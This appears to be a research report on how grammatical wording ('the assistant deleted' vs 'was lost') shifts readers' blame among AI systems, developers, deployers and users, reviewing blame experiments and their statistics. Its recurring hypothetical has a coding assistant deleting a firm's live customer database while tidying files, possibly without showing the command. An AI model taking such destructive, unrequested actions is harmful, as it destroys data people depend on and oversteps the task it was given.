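# How verb choice in describing AI outputs shifts blame among models, developers and users

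## How does a sentence about an AI say who did what?

Anyone describing an event must choose whom, if anyone, to present as the one who did it. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, there are more candidates than usual. A reporter or a company can write that the model did it, that the company's product did it, that a user made the model do it, or that it simply happened. Linguists have studied for decades how speakers mark these roles, and psychologists have tested whether the choice affects whom readers blame. Most of the evidence that it does comes from stories about people, and experiments on AI are few and recent.

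This report uses one invented example throughout. An engineer at a firm uses a coding assistant, built by another company, that takes instructions in ordinary English and runs commands on the firm's computers. The engineer asks it to tidy up some project files. The assistant runs a command that removes several folders, including one that holds the firm's customer database. In the first hours, nobody knows whether the assistant showed the engineer the command before running it, whether the firm has a working backup, or whether the assistant's developer had seen similar deletions in testing.

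The company that built the assistant is the developer, the firm that put it into service is the deployer, and the engineer is the user. Here are six ways to report what happened.

| Wording | Sentence | Presented as the actor | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as subject | "The assistant deleted the customer database." | The assistant | Engineer, firm, developer |
| AI as tool | "The firm deleted its customer database using a coding assistant." | The firm | Engineer, developer |
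| Developer as subject | "The developer released an assistant that deleted a customer database." | The developer for the release, the assistant for the deletion | Engineer, firm |
| User as subject | "The engineer deleted the customer database." | The engineer | Assistant, firm, developer |
| Passive with no actor | "The customer database was deleted." | Nobody | All four |
| Event with no actor | "The customer database was lost in an error." | Nobody | All four |

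A sentence that includes the developer needs two verbs, because "The developer deleted a customer database" would be false. One verb describes what the company did, and the other describes the deletion and has the assistant as its subject.

### The grammar

The subject of an English sentence is the noun phrase that the verb agrees with, normally the one in front of it. A transitive verb also takes an object ("deleted the database"), and an intransitive verb does not ("the database vanished"). According to Language Log's *The passive in English*, when the verb describes an action, the subject of an active sentence is usually the doer. In the passive, the object becomes the subject, and the doer either goes into a phrase with "by" or is left out.

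eCampusOntario's linguistics textbook page *Changing argument structure* compares three sentences. "The pirates sank the ship" is active and transitive. "The ship was sunk" is passive, and a writer can add "by the pirates". "The ship sank" is active and intransitive, and a writer can't add "by the pirates". Avoiding the passive, as writers are usually advised to do, therefore doesn't ensure that a sentence names the doer. "The database was deleted by the assistant" is passive but names the doer, while "the database vanished" is active and names no doer. *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive* (Pullum, 2014) collects many published complaints about "passives" that aren't passive.

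An agentive description has as its subject whoever brings the event about, while a non-agentive description reports the same event without naming anyone as bringing it about. The last two sentences in the table are both non-agentive, but they imply different things. According to Pullum, a passive without a "by" phrase still entails that some unspecified person or circumstance is responsible.

Readers seem to infer an unnamed doer from a passive verb as they read. *Implicit Argument Inferences in On-Line Comprehension* reports two experiments that compared passive sentences like "the ship was sunk" with intransitive ones like "the ship sank", each followed by a purpose that someone must have had, such as "to collect an insurance settlement". People read the purpose clause as fast after the passive as after a sentence that named the doer. After the intransitive, they read it more slowly and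 judged it less acceptable. Similarly, "The database was deleted to free up disk space" sounds normal, and the reader supplies someone who wanted the space, while "The database vanished to free up disk space" sounds wrong.

"Was lost" is more ambiguous. Pullum points out that "the door was locked" can mean either that someone locked it or that it was in a locked state, and "the database was lost" can be read in the same two ways. Even in the active voice, "lose" hardly describes an act, since "the firm lost its database" is mostly about who suffered.

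The writer also chooses a verb. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) uses a standard division from functional grammar into verbs of doing, verbs of thinking and knowing, and verbs of saying. "The assistant deleted the folder" uses an action verb, "the assistant thought the folder was unused" uses a mental verb, which implies a state of mind, and "the assistant admitted its mistake" uses a speech verb. Mental and speech verbs commit the writer to much more than action verbs do. Speech verbs are easy to overlook because they're so ordinary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) observes that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" already gives the chatbot the role of an agent, and readers may take the chatbot for an intentional speaker. The paper uses "anthropomorphism" as a general term for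 treating something that is not human as if it had human traits.

The linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991 that "agent" is a cluster of traits with no sharp boundary. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, lists them: taking part voluntarily, being aware, causing an event or a change in something else, moving relative to something else, and (Dowty was unsure about this one) existing independently of the event. The verb determines which of these traits its subject must have. "Assassinate" requires all of them. "See" requires awareness, but not taking part voluntarily or causing anything. Something that causes an event and moves, but isn't aware, is roughly what linguists call an instrument, such as a key that opens a door. Dowty thought awareness came in degrees, and gave computers as one of his examples, so his theory does not settle whether a coding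 assistant is an agent or an instrument.

A rough way to check what a verb implies about its subject is to put "accidentally" in front of it. "The assistant accidentally deleted the database" makes sense, so "delete" requires the subject to cause the result but not to intend it. "The assistant accidentally lied about the database" is close to a contradiction, so "lie" requires both intent and awareness.

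Readers also infer things that the verb doesn't require. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), participants rated the subjects of transitive sentences as more agent-like than the objects, even when the verb was made up, as in "The rom mecked the zarg". Subjects and objects did not differ on irrelevant traits like being liquid. So the subject position by itself seems to suggest some agency. But participants were rating isolated sentences, not assigning blame.

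AI-as-actor wording makes the AI the subject of an action verb, while AI-as-tool wording makes a person or company the actor and the AI the means. Both can describe good outcomes as well as disasters. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) gives two descriptions of the same event, one in which Scan AI "saved many lives by enabling doctors" to find cancers early and one in which doctors "saved many lives by using Scan AI."

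### Cause, blame and liability

People use "responsible" in three senses. Causal responsibility is how much someone or something caused an outcome, regardless of whether they deserve blame, so even a lightning strike can have a lot of it. Blame is the judgment that someone is at fault. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm.

Blame and legal liability can easily differ. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes American negligence law as generally requiring a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a factual cause, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damage. This is fairly close to how people ordinarily assign blame. But an employer can owe money for an employee's fault, and under strict product liability a manufacturer pays even if no one proves it was careless. The assistant is not a legal person, so even if a reader thinks it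 is at fault, no court can make it pay.

For blame, the most worked-out account is the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*. It describes the questions people ask, in their usual order:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent, meaning a person or group, cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but there is nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
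4. If so, what were the reasons? Good reasons reduce blame and bad ones increase it.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so? Blame for an unintended harm needs both the duty and the ability, and ability includes being able to foresee the harm.

Wording affects blame from the first step. Malle and colleagues distinguish outcomes from behaviors. Someone who finds a scratch on a car door has learned of an outcome and doesn't yet know whether any agent was involved. Someone who hears of a behavior already knows the agent and next considers whether the act was intentional. "The database was lost in an error" describes an outcome, while "The engineer deleted the customer database" describes a behavior, so the reader skips the question of whether an agent was involved and considers the engineer's intention, even though the sentence names the wrong person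 in this case.

The assistant ran the command, so it clearly played a causal part. Whether it acted intentionally depends on how one describes the event. It removed the folder as a step in the tidying, which looks intentional in a minimal sense, but nothing in the facts shows that it had registered what the folder held. Malle and colleagues also require that the norm applies to the agent in its role, and that the agent can understand and remember norms and adjust its behavior to them. An assistant that obeys a written rule against deleting files without asking meets part of that description. People disagree about whether it meets the rest. A reader who thinks it falls short will treat the assistant more or less like a faulty object and look for a person to blame.

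The engineer started the chain of events but did not mean to destroy anything, so the remaining questions are whether the engineer had a duty to prevent the destruction and whether they could have. Someone who works near customer data presumably has a duty to take care with it. The engineer could have stopped the command if the assistant displayed it and waited for approval, but probably not if the assistant ran it unannounced.

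The firm's systems let a coding assistant delete live customer records, which is a less dramatic contribution but possibly a more important one. The firm's duty is also the clearest of the four, since the customers gave their records only to the firm. It could presumably have restricted the assistant's access or kept a backup.

The developer built the AI and plausibly has a duty to test it and warn customers about what it finds. How much blame it bears for this deletion depends largely on what it saw in testing. If it had seen earlier versions wipe the wrong folder, it could have foreseen the deletion. Otherwise, it may still have been able to add a confirmation step, but it had less reason to think of it.

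Nguyen and colleagues did some testing of the model on cases like this. They gave 199 American participants short stories about harm involving generative AI, one of them about lost data, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause, duty and ability before asking for percentages of fault. After removing the AI from the list of possible culprits, they compared pairs of parties that a participant saw as unintentional causes. The party with more of the two attributes, duty and ability, received at least as much fault in 84 percent of pairs, against 58 percent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Parties with identical answers got shares within ten points only 37 percent of the time, against 27 percent by chance. So the answers predicted which party got more fault much better than they predicted how much each got.

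A reply to Malle and colleagues, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, disputes the order of the steps, arguing that the process runs in both directions and repeats. The psychologist Mark Alicke goes further and holds that people often dislike someone first, then adjust the facts to fit. In one of his studies, participants saw a driver speeding home to hide cocaine as more of a cause of a crash than a driver speeding home to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues answer that participants may reasonably have guessed that the first driver was more careless, and they cite four studies in which people lowered their blame on hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it on hearing damning ones. If the path model is right, a sentence affects blame mainly through the facts it supplies or withholds at each step, but if Alicke is right, a hostile verb could bias how a reader sees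 every later fact.

### What "accurate" means

In this report, a description is accurate if it implies nothing false or unestablished about cause, control, knowledge or intent. Implications include what readers will naturally infer from the description as well as what its words strictly entail.

By this standard, "the engineer deleted the customer database" fails, since the engineer neither ran the delete command nor asked for it. "The firm deleted its customer database using a coding assistant" also fails, though less obviously, because "using" suggests that somebody at the firm was steering the assistant toward that result. "The firm accidentally deleted its customer database while using a coding assistant" removes most of the problem.

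"The assistant deleted the customer database" is accurate, at least in the narrow sense that it identifies the cause correctly and uses a verb that doesn't imply will. However, Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that phrases such as "AI makes a decision" blur the human choices about data, thresholds and deployment. It recommends that statutes name developers, deployers and operators, and reserve "decide" for people and institutions. This advice makes sense for "decide" but fits "delete" less well, because no person chose the deletion in this invented example, and it would be false to say that a person deleted the database.

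Under the coding instructions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a sentence with an AI as its grammatical subject counts as anthropomorphic only if the wording also implies a human-like capacity or independent agency. Freire and colleagues allow that a system can act with some autonomy without having intentions or bearing moral responsibility. Poudyal points out that being the subject of a clause does not make something a moral agent.

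"The customer database was deleted" is true but almost useless to a customer who wants to know whom to call. Accuracy is only a minimum, because a sentence can be accurate and still leave out everyone who matters. "Lost in an error" sounds cautious, but "error" implies that nobody meant to remove the data, and in the first hours nobody has checked whether that is so.

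## Do people blame a person more when the verb names that person as the actor?

In the standard experiment on this question, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a vignette, or short written story, about a restaurant fire. Mrs. Smith gets up from dinner and clumsily sets fire to a napkin, a tablecloth and a carpet. Roughly half the students read an agentive description, with phrases like "she toppled the candle", and the rest read a non-agentive one, with phrases like "the candle toppled". Both versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, and both make it fairly obvious that Mrs. Smith's movements start the fire. The students then rated how much she was to blame and decided how much of the restaurant's $1,500 loss she should pay.

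Students who read the agentive version blamed her more and charged her 36 percent more. Two further studies produced differences in the same direction. These are the averages:

| Study | Participants | Judgment | Agentive | Non-agentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | 236 students | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Restaurant fire | 236 students | Payment, out of $1,500 | $935 | $689 |
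| Fire, with a panel's blame rating | 179 students | Payment, out of $1,500 | $731 | $578 |
| Super Bowl | 589 people online | Justin Timberlake's share of blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |
| Super Bowl | 589 people online | Timberlake's fine, out of $550,000 | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The second study tested whether the wording affects payment directly or only by changing how much people blame Mrs. Smith. Students read the same story plus the verdict of an invented review panel, which had scored her blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Students who saw a 7 asked for $974 on average, and students who saw a 1 asked for $426. The wording still added $153, a bit over a quarter of that gap. Fausey and Boroditsky conclude that wording affects punishment even when blame is constant. That goes slightly too far, because they fixed only the panel's opinion, and students could still disagree with it.

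In the third study, participants judged the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, which ended with Janet Jackson's breast exposed on national television and which nearly all of them already knew about. In the agentive version, Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice", and in the other, "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some participants only read the text, while others also watched a six-second clip, either before or after reading. The wording made about as much difference to people who had watched the clip as to those who had not.

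Participants in that study divided 100 percent of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. With the agentive wording, Timberlake's share went up by about eight points, the share for chance went down by about nine, and Jackson's barely moved. So the agentive verb shifted blame to Timberlake from chance rather than from Jackson. The result for fines is less reliable than it looks in the table. More than half of all answers were $0, probably because the question mentioned that a court had thrown out the real fine. Forty-seven percent of the agentive group fined Timberlake, compared with 39 percent of the other group.

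Fausey and Boroditsky also examined the records of 197,745 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Cases with "broke it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict 76 percent of the time, against 70 percent for cases with "it broke". Guilty verdicts were also more common with "burned it" than with "it burned" (77 against 57 percent) and, in trials for killing, with "killed" than with "died" (65 against 56 percent).

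These figures can't show that verbs cause convictions. A witness who saw the defendant smash a window will say "he broke it", and that defendant is also more likely to be guilty. Strong evidence would produce both the verb and the verdict, even if no juror noticed the verb. Fausey and Boroditsky make this point themselves, and it is why they needed experiments.

### The replication

In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated both restaurant studies with the original materials, in English with American residents and in Croatian with students. They registered their plan before collecting the data.

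The effect replicated in English. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis from Zagreb that follows up the replication, reports the effect sizes as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Among the American participants, d was 0.58 for blame and 0.47 for payment, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 in the original study. The effect also appeared in the version with the panel's verdict, where wording accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in payments, compared with 3 percent in the original.

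In Croatian the effect on blame fell to 0.18, and the wording had no detectable effect on payment in either study. Tonković and colleagues suggest that Croatian students may not expect a restaurant guest to pay for an accident, even when the guest is at fault. They also suggest that speakers of the two languages may normally describe accidents differently, which matters for explaining the effect of wording.

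A 2019 conference poster by Sudo, Durant and colleagues, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus ‘the Napkin Ignited'*, tested undergraduates. The wording again affected both blame and payment, as did the race of the person in the story. Wording and race did not interact significantly.

The effect looks solid for English speakers judging Mrs. Smith, but there may be something special about that one story. Posavec wrote thirteen new stories in Croatian, about things like an overflowing bath, a stamp collection dropped in the sea and a white dress washed with a red shirt. Each of 462 people read all thirteen, with the wording of each story chosen at random. The agentive wording raised blame in four stories, all by small amounts, and raised the penalty in none. In four of the other nine, people blamed the person slightly less after the agentive version, though not significantly.

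Four significant results in thirteen stories is more than chance would usually produce, since a test at the 5 percent level should give a false positive in fewer than one of them on average. It is still weak support for an effect that people often describe as a general fact about language. Problems with the study may partly explain this. Participants must have worked out by the second or third story that the study was about blame, and 38 percent of those who opened the questionnaire never finished it. But the story that everyone read first, which had six changed verbs and most closely matched the original set-up, showed no effect. Posavec proposes running the thirteen stories in English, which would help to show whether the language or the choice of story is responsible.

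Only one of the thirteen passed a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons. In that story, a beginner loses control of his drone and hits a cyclist. In the non-agentive version, the drone heads for the cyclist and crashes into the bicycle, which makes the drone, another moving thing, the subject. Posavec suspects that this is why the owner was blamed less. His blame rating was 4.83 on a 7-point scale, against 5.40 when the text described him as flying the drone into the bicycle.

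### Why a verb might change a judgment

One explanation is that the wording changes how readers picture the event. "She toppled the candle" draws attention to Mrs. Smith's action, which readers would still have in mind when asked about blame. Memory experiments fit this account. As Posavec recounts, Fausey and other colleagues showed videos of accidents and deliberate acts to speakers of English and Japanese. Both groups mostly used agentive descriptions for the deliberate acts, but the Japanese speakers used more non-agentive ones for the accidents and were worse at remembering who had caused them. In a further experiment, English speakers who had just read agentive sentences were better at remembering who did what in events they had already seen. These experiments tested memory rather than blame, but it's plausible that people find it easier to blame someone whose part in the event is clear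 in their minds.

The other explanation is that readers infer from the verb what the writer believes, and treat that belief as evidence about who is to blame. English speakers normally name the person as the actor even when describing an accident. So a writer who writes "the candle toppled" instead of "she toppled the candle" probably has a reason, most likely that they don't think it was really her fault. In a review of research on framing (the effects of describing the same thing in different ways), Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly regard many such effects as a sensible response to messages that carry different information.

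*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example unrelated to accidents. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" leads some people to think that boys have more natural talent, compared with the same sentence with the groups swapped. The two sentences are logically equivalent, but a listener may wonder why the speaker used boys as the standard and conclude that the speaker takes boys' ability for granted.

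For a verb to work as testimony, it has to be reasonably good evidence of what the speaker thinks. To check this, Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023), in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, had participants describe an event themselves instead of giving them a description. Participants watched an intentional, accidental or bystander version of the event, described it in their own words, and said how much the person should pay for the damage. Those who thought the person had acted on purpose were more likely to choose agentive verbs, and participants who chose agentive verbs tended to set higher payments. This correlation doesn't show that choosing the verb changed anybody's mind, but it does mean that a listener who hears "she broke it" and concludes that the speaker thinks she meant to is making a fairly good guess.

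The evidence from ordinary writing has the same two-way problem. Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, analyzed over 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a conflict they were in and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Posts that got different verdicts differed in how often the posters used the passive about themselves, and in how often they presented themselves as the one acting or the one acted upon. *The blame game* (2023), a study of blame on social media, found less blame for posters who described themselves as suffering more harm than the other party. Describing oneself as the victim may reduce blame, but people who suffered more harm may also describe themselves that way because it's true, and the voters may have judged them correctly.

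The inference account fits the Croatian results better. If Croatian speakers routinely say that the candle toppled, the phrase reveals little about what a writer thinks, so the wording should have less effect. But this is a guess, because nobody has good data on how Croatian speakers usually describe accidents. The pattern is clearer in Spanish, and the consequences can be serious. Fausey and Boroditsky cite a Californian case in which a Spanish-speaking defendant said "se me cayó", roughly "to me it happened that she fell", and the interpreter translated it as "I dropped her". According to Posavec, the police officer took this as an admission of guilt.

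Who is speaking also seems to matter in apologies. Posavec describes an experiment by Wang and McGlone (2019) in which people read an apology with either agentive or non-agentive wording. Those who read the agentive apology thought the speaker was taking more responsibility and felt more regret, and they judged the act less harmful and less intentional. So saying "I broke it" seems to help the culprit, whereas a third party saying "she broke it" hurts her. That is hard to explain if the verb only gives readers a clearer picture of the act, because the picture should be much the same whoever is speaking.

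Another possible explanation is that the two versions state slightly different facts. "Timberlake tore part of the bodice" identifies him as the cause of the tear, while "part of the bodice tore" gives no cause. On the path model, readers who learn that he caused it should blame him more. Fausey and Boroditsky had a similar concern, which is one reason they showed people the video. But six seconds of footage may not settle whether he tore the costume or it gave way, so the text could still have supplied information that the video lacked.

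These explanations are compatible, and all may be partly right. Neither Fausey and Boroditsky nor Tonković and colleagues asked participants what they thought the writer believed, though that would be the obvious next step. If wording works mainly through the picture it creates, it should affect readers whoever the author is. If it works mainly because readers infer what the writer believes, it should affect them less when they distrust the author or know that the author has something to hide.

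### Crash reports and police killings

Most of these experiments use wording that researchers invented. Studies of news reports come closer to what people read, but they usually change several things at once.

Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, wrote three versions of a fictitious German news report about a driver who kills a pedestrian, and showed one version to each of 1,537 people chosen to be representative of the German population. The first version imitated normal German crash reporting, with a headline that translates as "Pedestrian hit by car" and a text in which the pedestrian "fell" and injured himself. The second made the driver the subject of active verbs and replaced "accident" with "collision". The third kept those changes and added that the road had no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit and that five pedestrians had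 died in the city that year. It also dropped the claim that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian.

Readers of the normal version gave the driver 43.5 percent of the responsibility. This rose to 48.1 percent with the new verbs and 54.8 percent with the added context, while the pedestrian's share fell from 48.9 to 44.4 and then to 33.2 percent. Unlike the Super Bowl wording, the new verbs shifted a few points of responsibility from one person to another, and the added context shifted considerably more. Support for taking away the driver's license rose from 30 to 36 to 49 percent. The severity of the penalties followed no clear pattern. Readers of the second version wanted the longest jail terms but the shortest license bans.

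Two studies of crash reporting differ on whether naming the machine is an improvement, which bears directly on AI. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in their German study, object to "hit by a car" because the car stands in for the person driving it. They based their study on an American one by Goddard and colleagues (2019), in which naming the car was part of the improvement. According to Rutgers' *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020), one change there was from "A pedestrian was hit and killed" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car." A sentence that names the car gives readers more information than one that names neither the car nor the driver, but less than one that names the driver.

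Research on police killings has examined both how often the news obscures the actor and how this affects readers. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) used software to analyze American television news captions from 2013 to 2019, covering about 6,000 killings by police and 8,000 by civilians. The software detected passives (with or without the killer named), intransitive verbs ("a man dies") and nouns used in place of verbs ("officer-involved shooting").

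At least one of these appeared in 35.6 percent of stories about police killings, compared with 28.8 percent of stories about civilian killings. The gap was wider in the opening sentence. The comparison includes only civilian killings where the story identified a suspect. That restriction matters because a reporter who doesn't yet know who fired the gun has little choice but to write "a man was killed".

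In an online experiment, 2,402 people read about a police killing in one of four versions: active, passive naming the officer, passive naming nobody, or intransitive. The more a version obscured the officer's role, the less participants tended to hold the officer morally responsible and want penalties, as the grammar would predict. When the story said that the victim had a weapon, the effects were smaller, and only the two versions that left the officer out still made a detectable difference. Readers who think the officer had a good reason already assign less blame, so the wording has less to reduce.

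Moreno-Medina and colleagues found no sign that a station's owner or political leaning explained its wording. But in six cities where they could get the police department's statements, more obscure statements went with more obscure news coverage. After officers shot and killed a 14-year-old girl in a dressing room, the Los Angeles police tweeted that "one of the officer's rounds penetrated a wall" and that the girl "was struck by gunfire". The first phrase makes the bullet the subject, and the second doesn't mention who fired. If reporters copy wording like this from the people they cover, much of the choice happens before they start writing.

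### What carries over to AI

The findings apply most directly when a sentence about an AI incident concerns what a person or company did. Suppose the firm whose coding assistant removed the customer database tells its customers that "the database was lost". The evidence gives fair reason to expect that English-speaking readers will blame the firm less than if it had written "we gave a coding assistant access to live customer records". Part of that difference would come from the extra fact in the second version, as in the German crash study, where the added facts mattered more than the verbs. If the inference account is right, a notice from the firm may also work differently from a news report, because customers might read "was lost" as an evasion and think worse of the firm for it.

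The effect of "the assistant deleted the database" is much harder to predict. In every study above, readers can blame a human actor. The main alternative to blaming Mrs. Smith is to call the event bad luck, and in the police stories the officer is the only plausible culprit. The deletion involves an engineer, a firm, a developer and a piece of software, and readers may not think software can deserve blame at all. An agentive sentence about Mrs. Smith leads readers to blame her, but one about the assistant could lead them to blame the assistant, the company that built it, or no one.

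The drone and car examples are the closest these studies come to AI, since in both the machine is the subject of the sentence and its operator seems to get less blame. The crash researchers recommend naming the person instead of the machine. That is usually right for cars, because the driver is steering and "a driver hit a pedestrian" is true, but it does not always work for AI. If an AI model deleted a database, "the engineer deleted the database" is false, and the restaurant studies suggest that it would still move blame onto the engineer.

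## Does describing an AI as the actor take blame off the people behind it?

Wording can shift blame from a company to its AI only if readers are willing to blame something nonhuman. Older research suggests that they sometimes are. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, by Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor, cites Dragojevic and colleagues (2014), who found that people held radon gas more responsible when a text made the gas the subject of transitive verbs. McGlynn and McGlone (2019) found much the same for obesity, and an earlier experiment found that this kind of wording made leaflets about the H1N1 flu virus more persuasive.

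Radon and viruses are causes more than culprits, though. A reader who takes the danger of radon more seriously may well still think that a landlord should have tested for it. Petersen and Almor point out that earlier researchers mostly studied how such wording changes people's view of a technology, and left out the people who make it.

Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel came closer to AI by testing two descriptions of a factory robot. In one, "Paul waits patiently" during the employees' lunch break, and in the other, a machine called UR-5 "is switched to idle mode". Factory workers in their 2022 study saw the robot as more humanlike after reading about Paul, but technology students in their 2023 study did not. Kopp and colleagues suggested that the students' greater knowledge of robots might explain the difference, but the two studies also used different methods. The descriptions differ in several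 ways at once, including the robot's name, the hint of a temperament in "patiently", and whether a person controls its breaks. Even if people see a robot as more humanlike, that doesn't necessarily mean they blame it.

### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

Petersen and Almor designed their own experiment around the idea that experience with AI makes people less susceptible to this kind of wording. On one theory of anthropomorphism, people treat a thing as if it had goals and beliefs when they can't otherwise predict what it will do. Someone who knows little about how AI works may therefore adopt whatever picture of it a text supplies, while someone who knows more already has a picture and should be harder to sway. If the wording only marked the AI as a cause, without making it seem like a person, experience should make no difference.

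Petersen and Almor wrote one vignette in two versions. A company called Health A.I. puts out a chatbot called Dr. A.I., which gives dangerous advice about treating a cold. Several people follow the advice and end up in the hospital, one dies, and the families prepare to sue the company. These are the parts that differ:

| Part of the story | AI as actor | AI as tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who became famous | The chatbot | The company |
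| What the company did | Released the chatbot | Created the chatbot |
| The chatbot's purpose | It "tried to provide" good advice | It "was designed to provide" good advice |
| Where the advice came from | "what it knew" about users | "the company's data" about users |
| The harmful act | It "made an error when it recommended" the cure | A recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |

These edits change more than grammar. "Tried" and "knew" are mental verbs, and "recommended" is a speech verb. The word "error" appears only in the AI-as-actor version, so only those readers learn from the text itself that the AI got something wrong. "The company's data" also appears in only one version, where it implies that the company contributed to the advice. But the AI-as-tool version is a weak example of its kind. Its key sentence is passive, with Dr. A.I. in the "by" phrase, so the chatbot still produces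 the bad advice. Neither version has a sentence like "Health A.I. gave dangerous advice using a chatbot". Both versions also end with the lawsuit against the company, so every reader learns whom the families hold responsible.

Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes. They dropped 35 who did not finish or could not retell the story afterward, including one who remembered that "The company failed in the aspect of a home invasion." The remaining 122 rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were, on a scale from 1 to 100. These are the averages:

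| Party | AI as actor (57 students) | AI as tool (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

On average the wording made almost no difference. Participants held the company slightly more responsible when the AI was the actor, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor predicted. But the groups are small and the ratings vary a lot. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect on the company, calculated from the printed figures, runs from about 5 points less responsibility to about 11 points more. An effect of about eight points, as in the Super Bowl experiment, could easily go unnoticed in a sample this size.

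Petersen and Almor reasonably argue that averages summarize these ratings poorly, because the students disagreed sharply about whether an AI can be responsible at all. Sixteen gave it 0 (although the scale nominally started at 1), twelve gave it 50 and eleven gave it 100, so the average of 49 describes few of them. Petersen and Almor therefore used a model that treats ratings as ranked categories. It estimates how the wording, and each student's self-rated experience with AI, change the odds that a rating falls above any given point on the scale.

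Their results differ by party:

- **The AI.** Students with less experience held it more responsible, whatever the wording. AI-as-actor wording raised its responsibility further among the less experienced students, but not among the more experienced ones (p = .032).
- **The company.** AI-as-actor wording lowered its responsibility (p = .036), and the reduction was larger among the more experienced (p = .015).
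- **The patients.** Neither wording nor experience made a detectable difference.

Petersen and Almor's explanation is that the experienced students did picture the event differently after reading about an active AI, but balked at holding software responsible. If they are right, experience keeps people from blaming the chatbot but not from blaming the company less. The experienced students would then have held the company less responsible without holding anyone else more responsible, which is possible because they rated each party separately instead of dividing a fixed total.

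### How far to trust it

There are several reasons for caution. The experiment uses a single vignette. Petersen and Almor fitted several statistical models for each party and kept the ones that scored best on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The three p-values for wording are fairly close to the usual .05 cutoff, and only the smallest would pass a standard correction for testing three parties, by a narrow margin. The p-value reported for the company, .036, also doesn't match its reported z of -2.01, which corresponds to .044.

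A bigger problem is that the signs of the statistics don't match Petersen and Almor's account of the company's responsibility. A model like this has one number for the effect of wording and another, the interaction, for how that effect changes with experience. For the AI's rating, the two z-values are -1.86 and 2.13, which Petersen and Almor read as a rise in the AI's responsibility among novices that disappears with experience. That reading works only if a negative number for wording means that AI-as-tool wording produced lower ratings. The z-values for the company's rating have the same signs, -2.01 and 2.42, so on the same reading AI-as-actor wording *raised* the company's responsibility among novices and lowered it only among more experienced students. If the signs are read the other way, the wording reduced the company's responsibility among novices, but the reduction got weaker with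 experience, and Petersen and Almor write that it got stronger.

The reading in which novices blamed the company more would also explain the averages. Most of the students were novices, with a median experience rating of 10 out of 100, and the company's average rating was higher when the AI was the actor. This is an inference from the printed numbers, and the mistake could instead be a miscopied plus or minus sign. Petersen and Almor have posted their data, so rerunning the model would settle the question. Until somebody does, the claim that AI-as-actor wording protects companies has weaker support than a quick reading suggests. Petersen states the claim without qualification in *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, writing that such wording causes "all participants" to assign the company less responsibility.

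The question was also ambiguous. Students rated how "responsible" each party was, and a student who gives Dr. A.I. 100 may mean only that it was causally responsible, because the bad advice came from it. That student could still blame the company for everything.

Petersen and Almor defend their sample size by showing that the effect size changed little over the last fifteen students. But that effect size is for the whole model of the AI's rating, in which experience mattered much more than wording, and it doesn't cover the company. They acknowledge that "experienced" is relative. Their participants were mainly first- and second-year undergraduates, and the "high" group in their plots is the 42 students who rated their own experience above the average of about 20 out of 100, so the study leaves open how a software engineer would respond.

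If inexperience makes readers easier to sway, the effect on how much responsibility they assign to the AI may already be shrinking as people gain experience with AI. Petersen and Almor submitted their paper in September 2024. In early 2026, 89 percent of the American participants in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* had used a chatbot, though none had a computing background.

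Petersen (2025) extended this work in a doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, which combined judgment tasks with eye-tracking, a method that records where and for how long people look as they read. Describing the AI as the actor made people see it as more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. It also made verbs that normally need a living subject easier to process when the subject was an AI.

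People tend to see an agent behind bad events more readily than behind good ones. Petersen's third finding is that this bias was smaller after wording that made the AI the actor, which Petersen takes as a sign that readers saw the AI as an agent and not an object. Presumably, people suspect an object of having a will mainly when it does harm, but credit an agent with its successes too.

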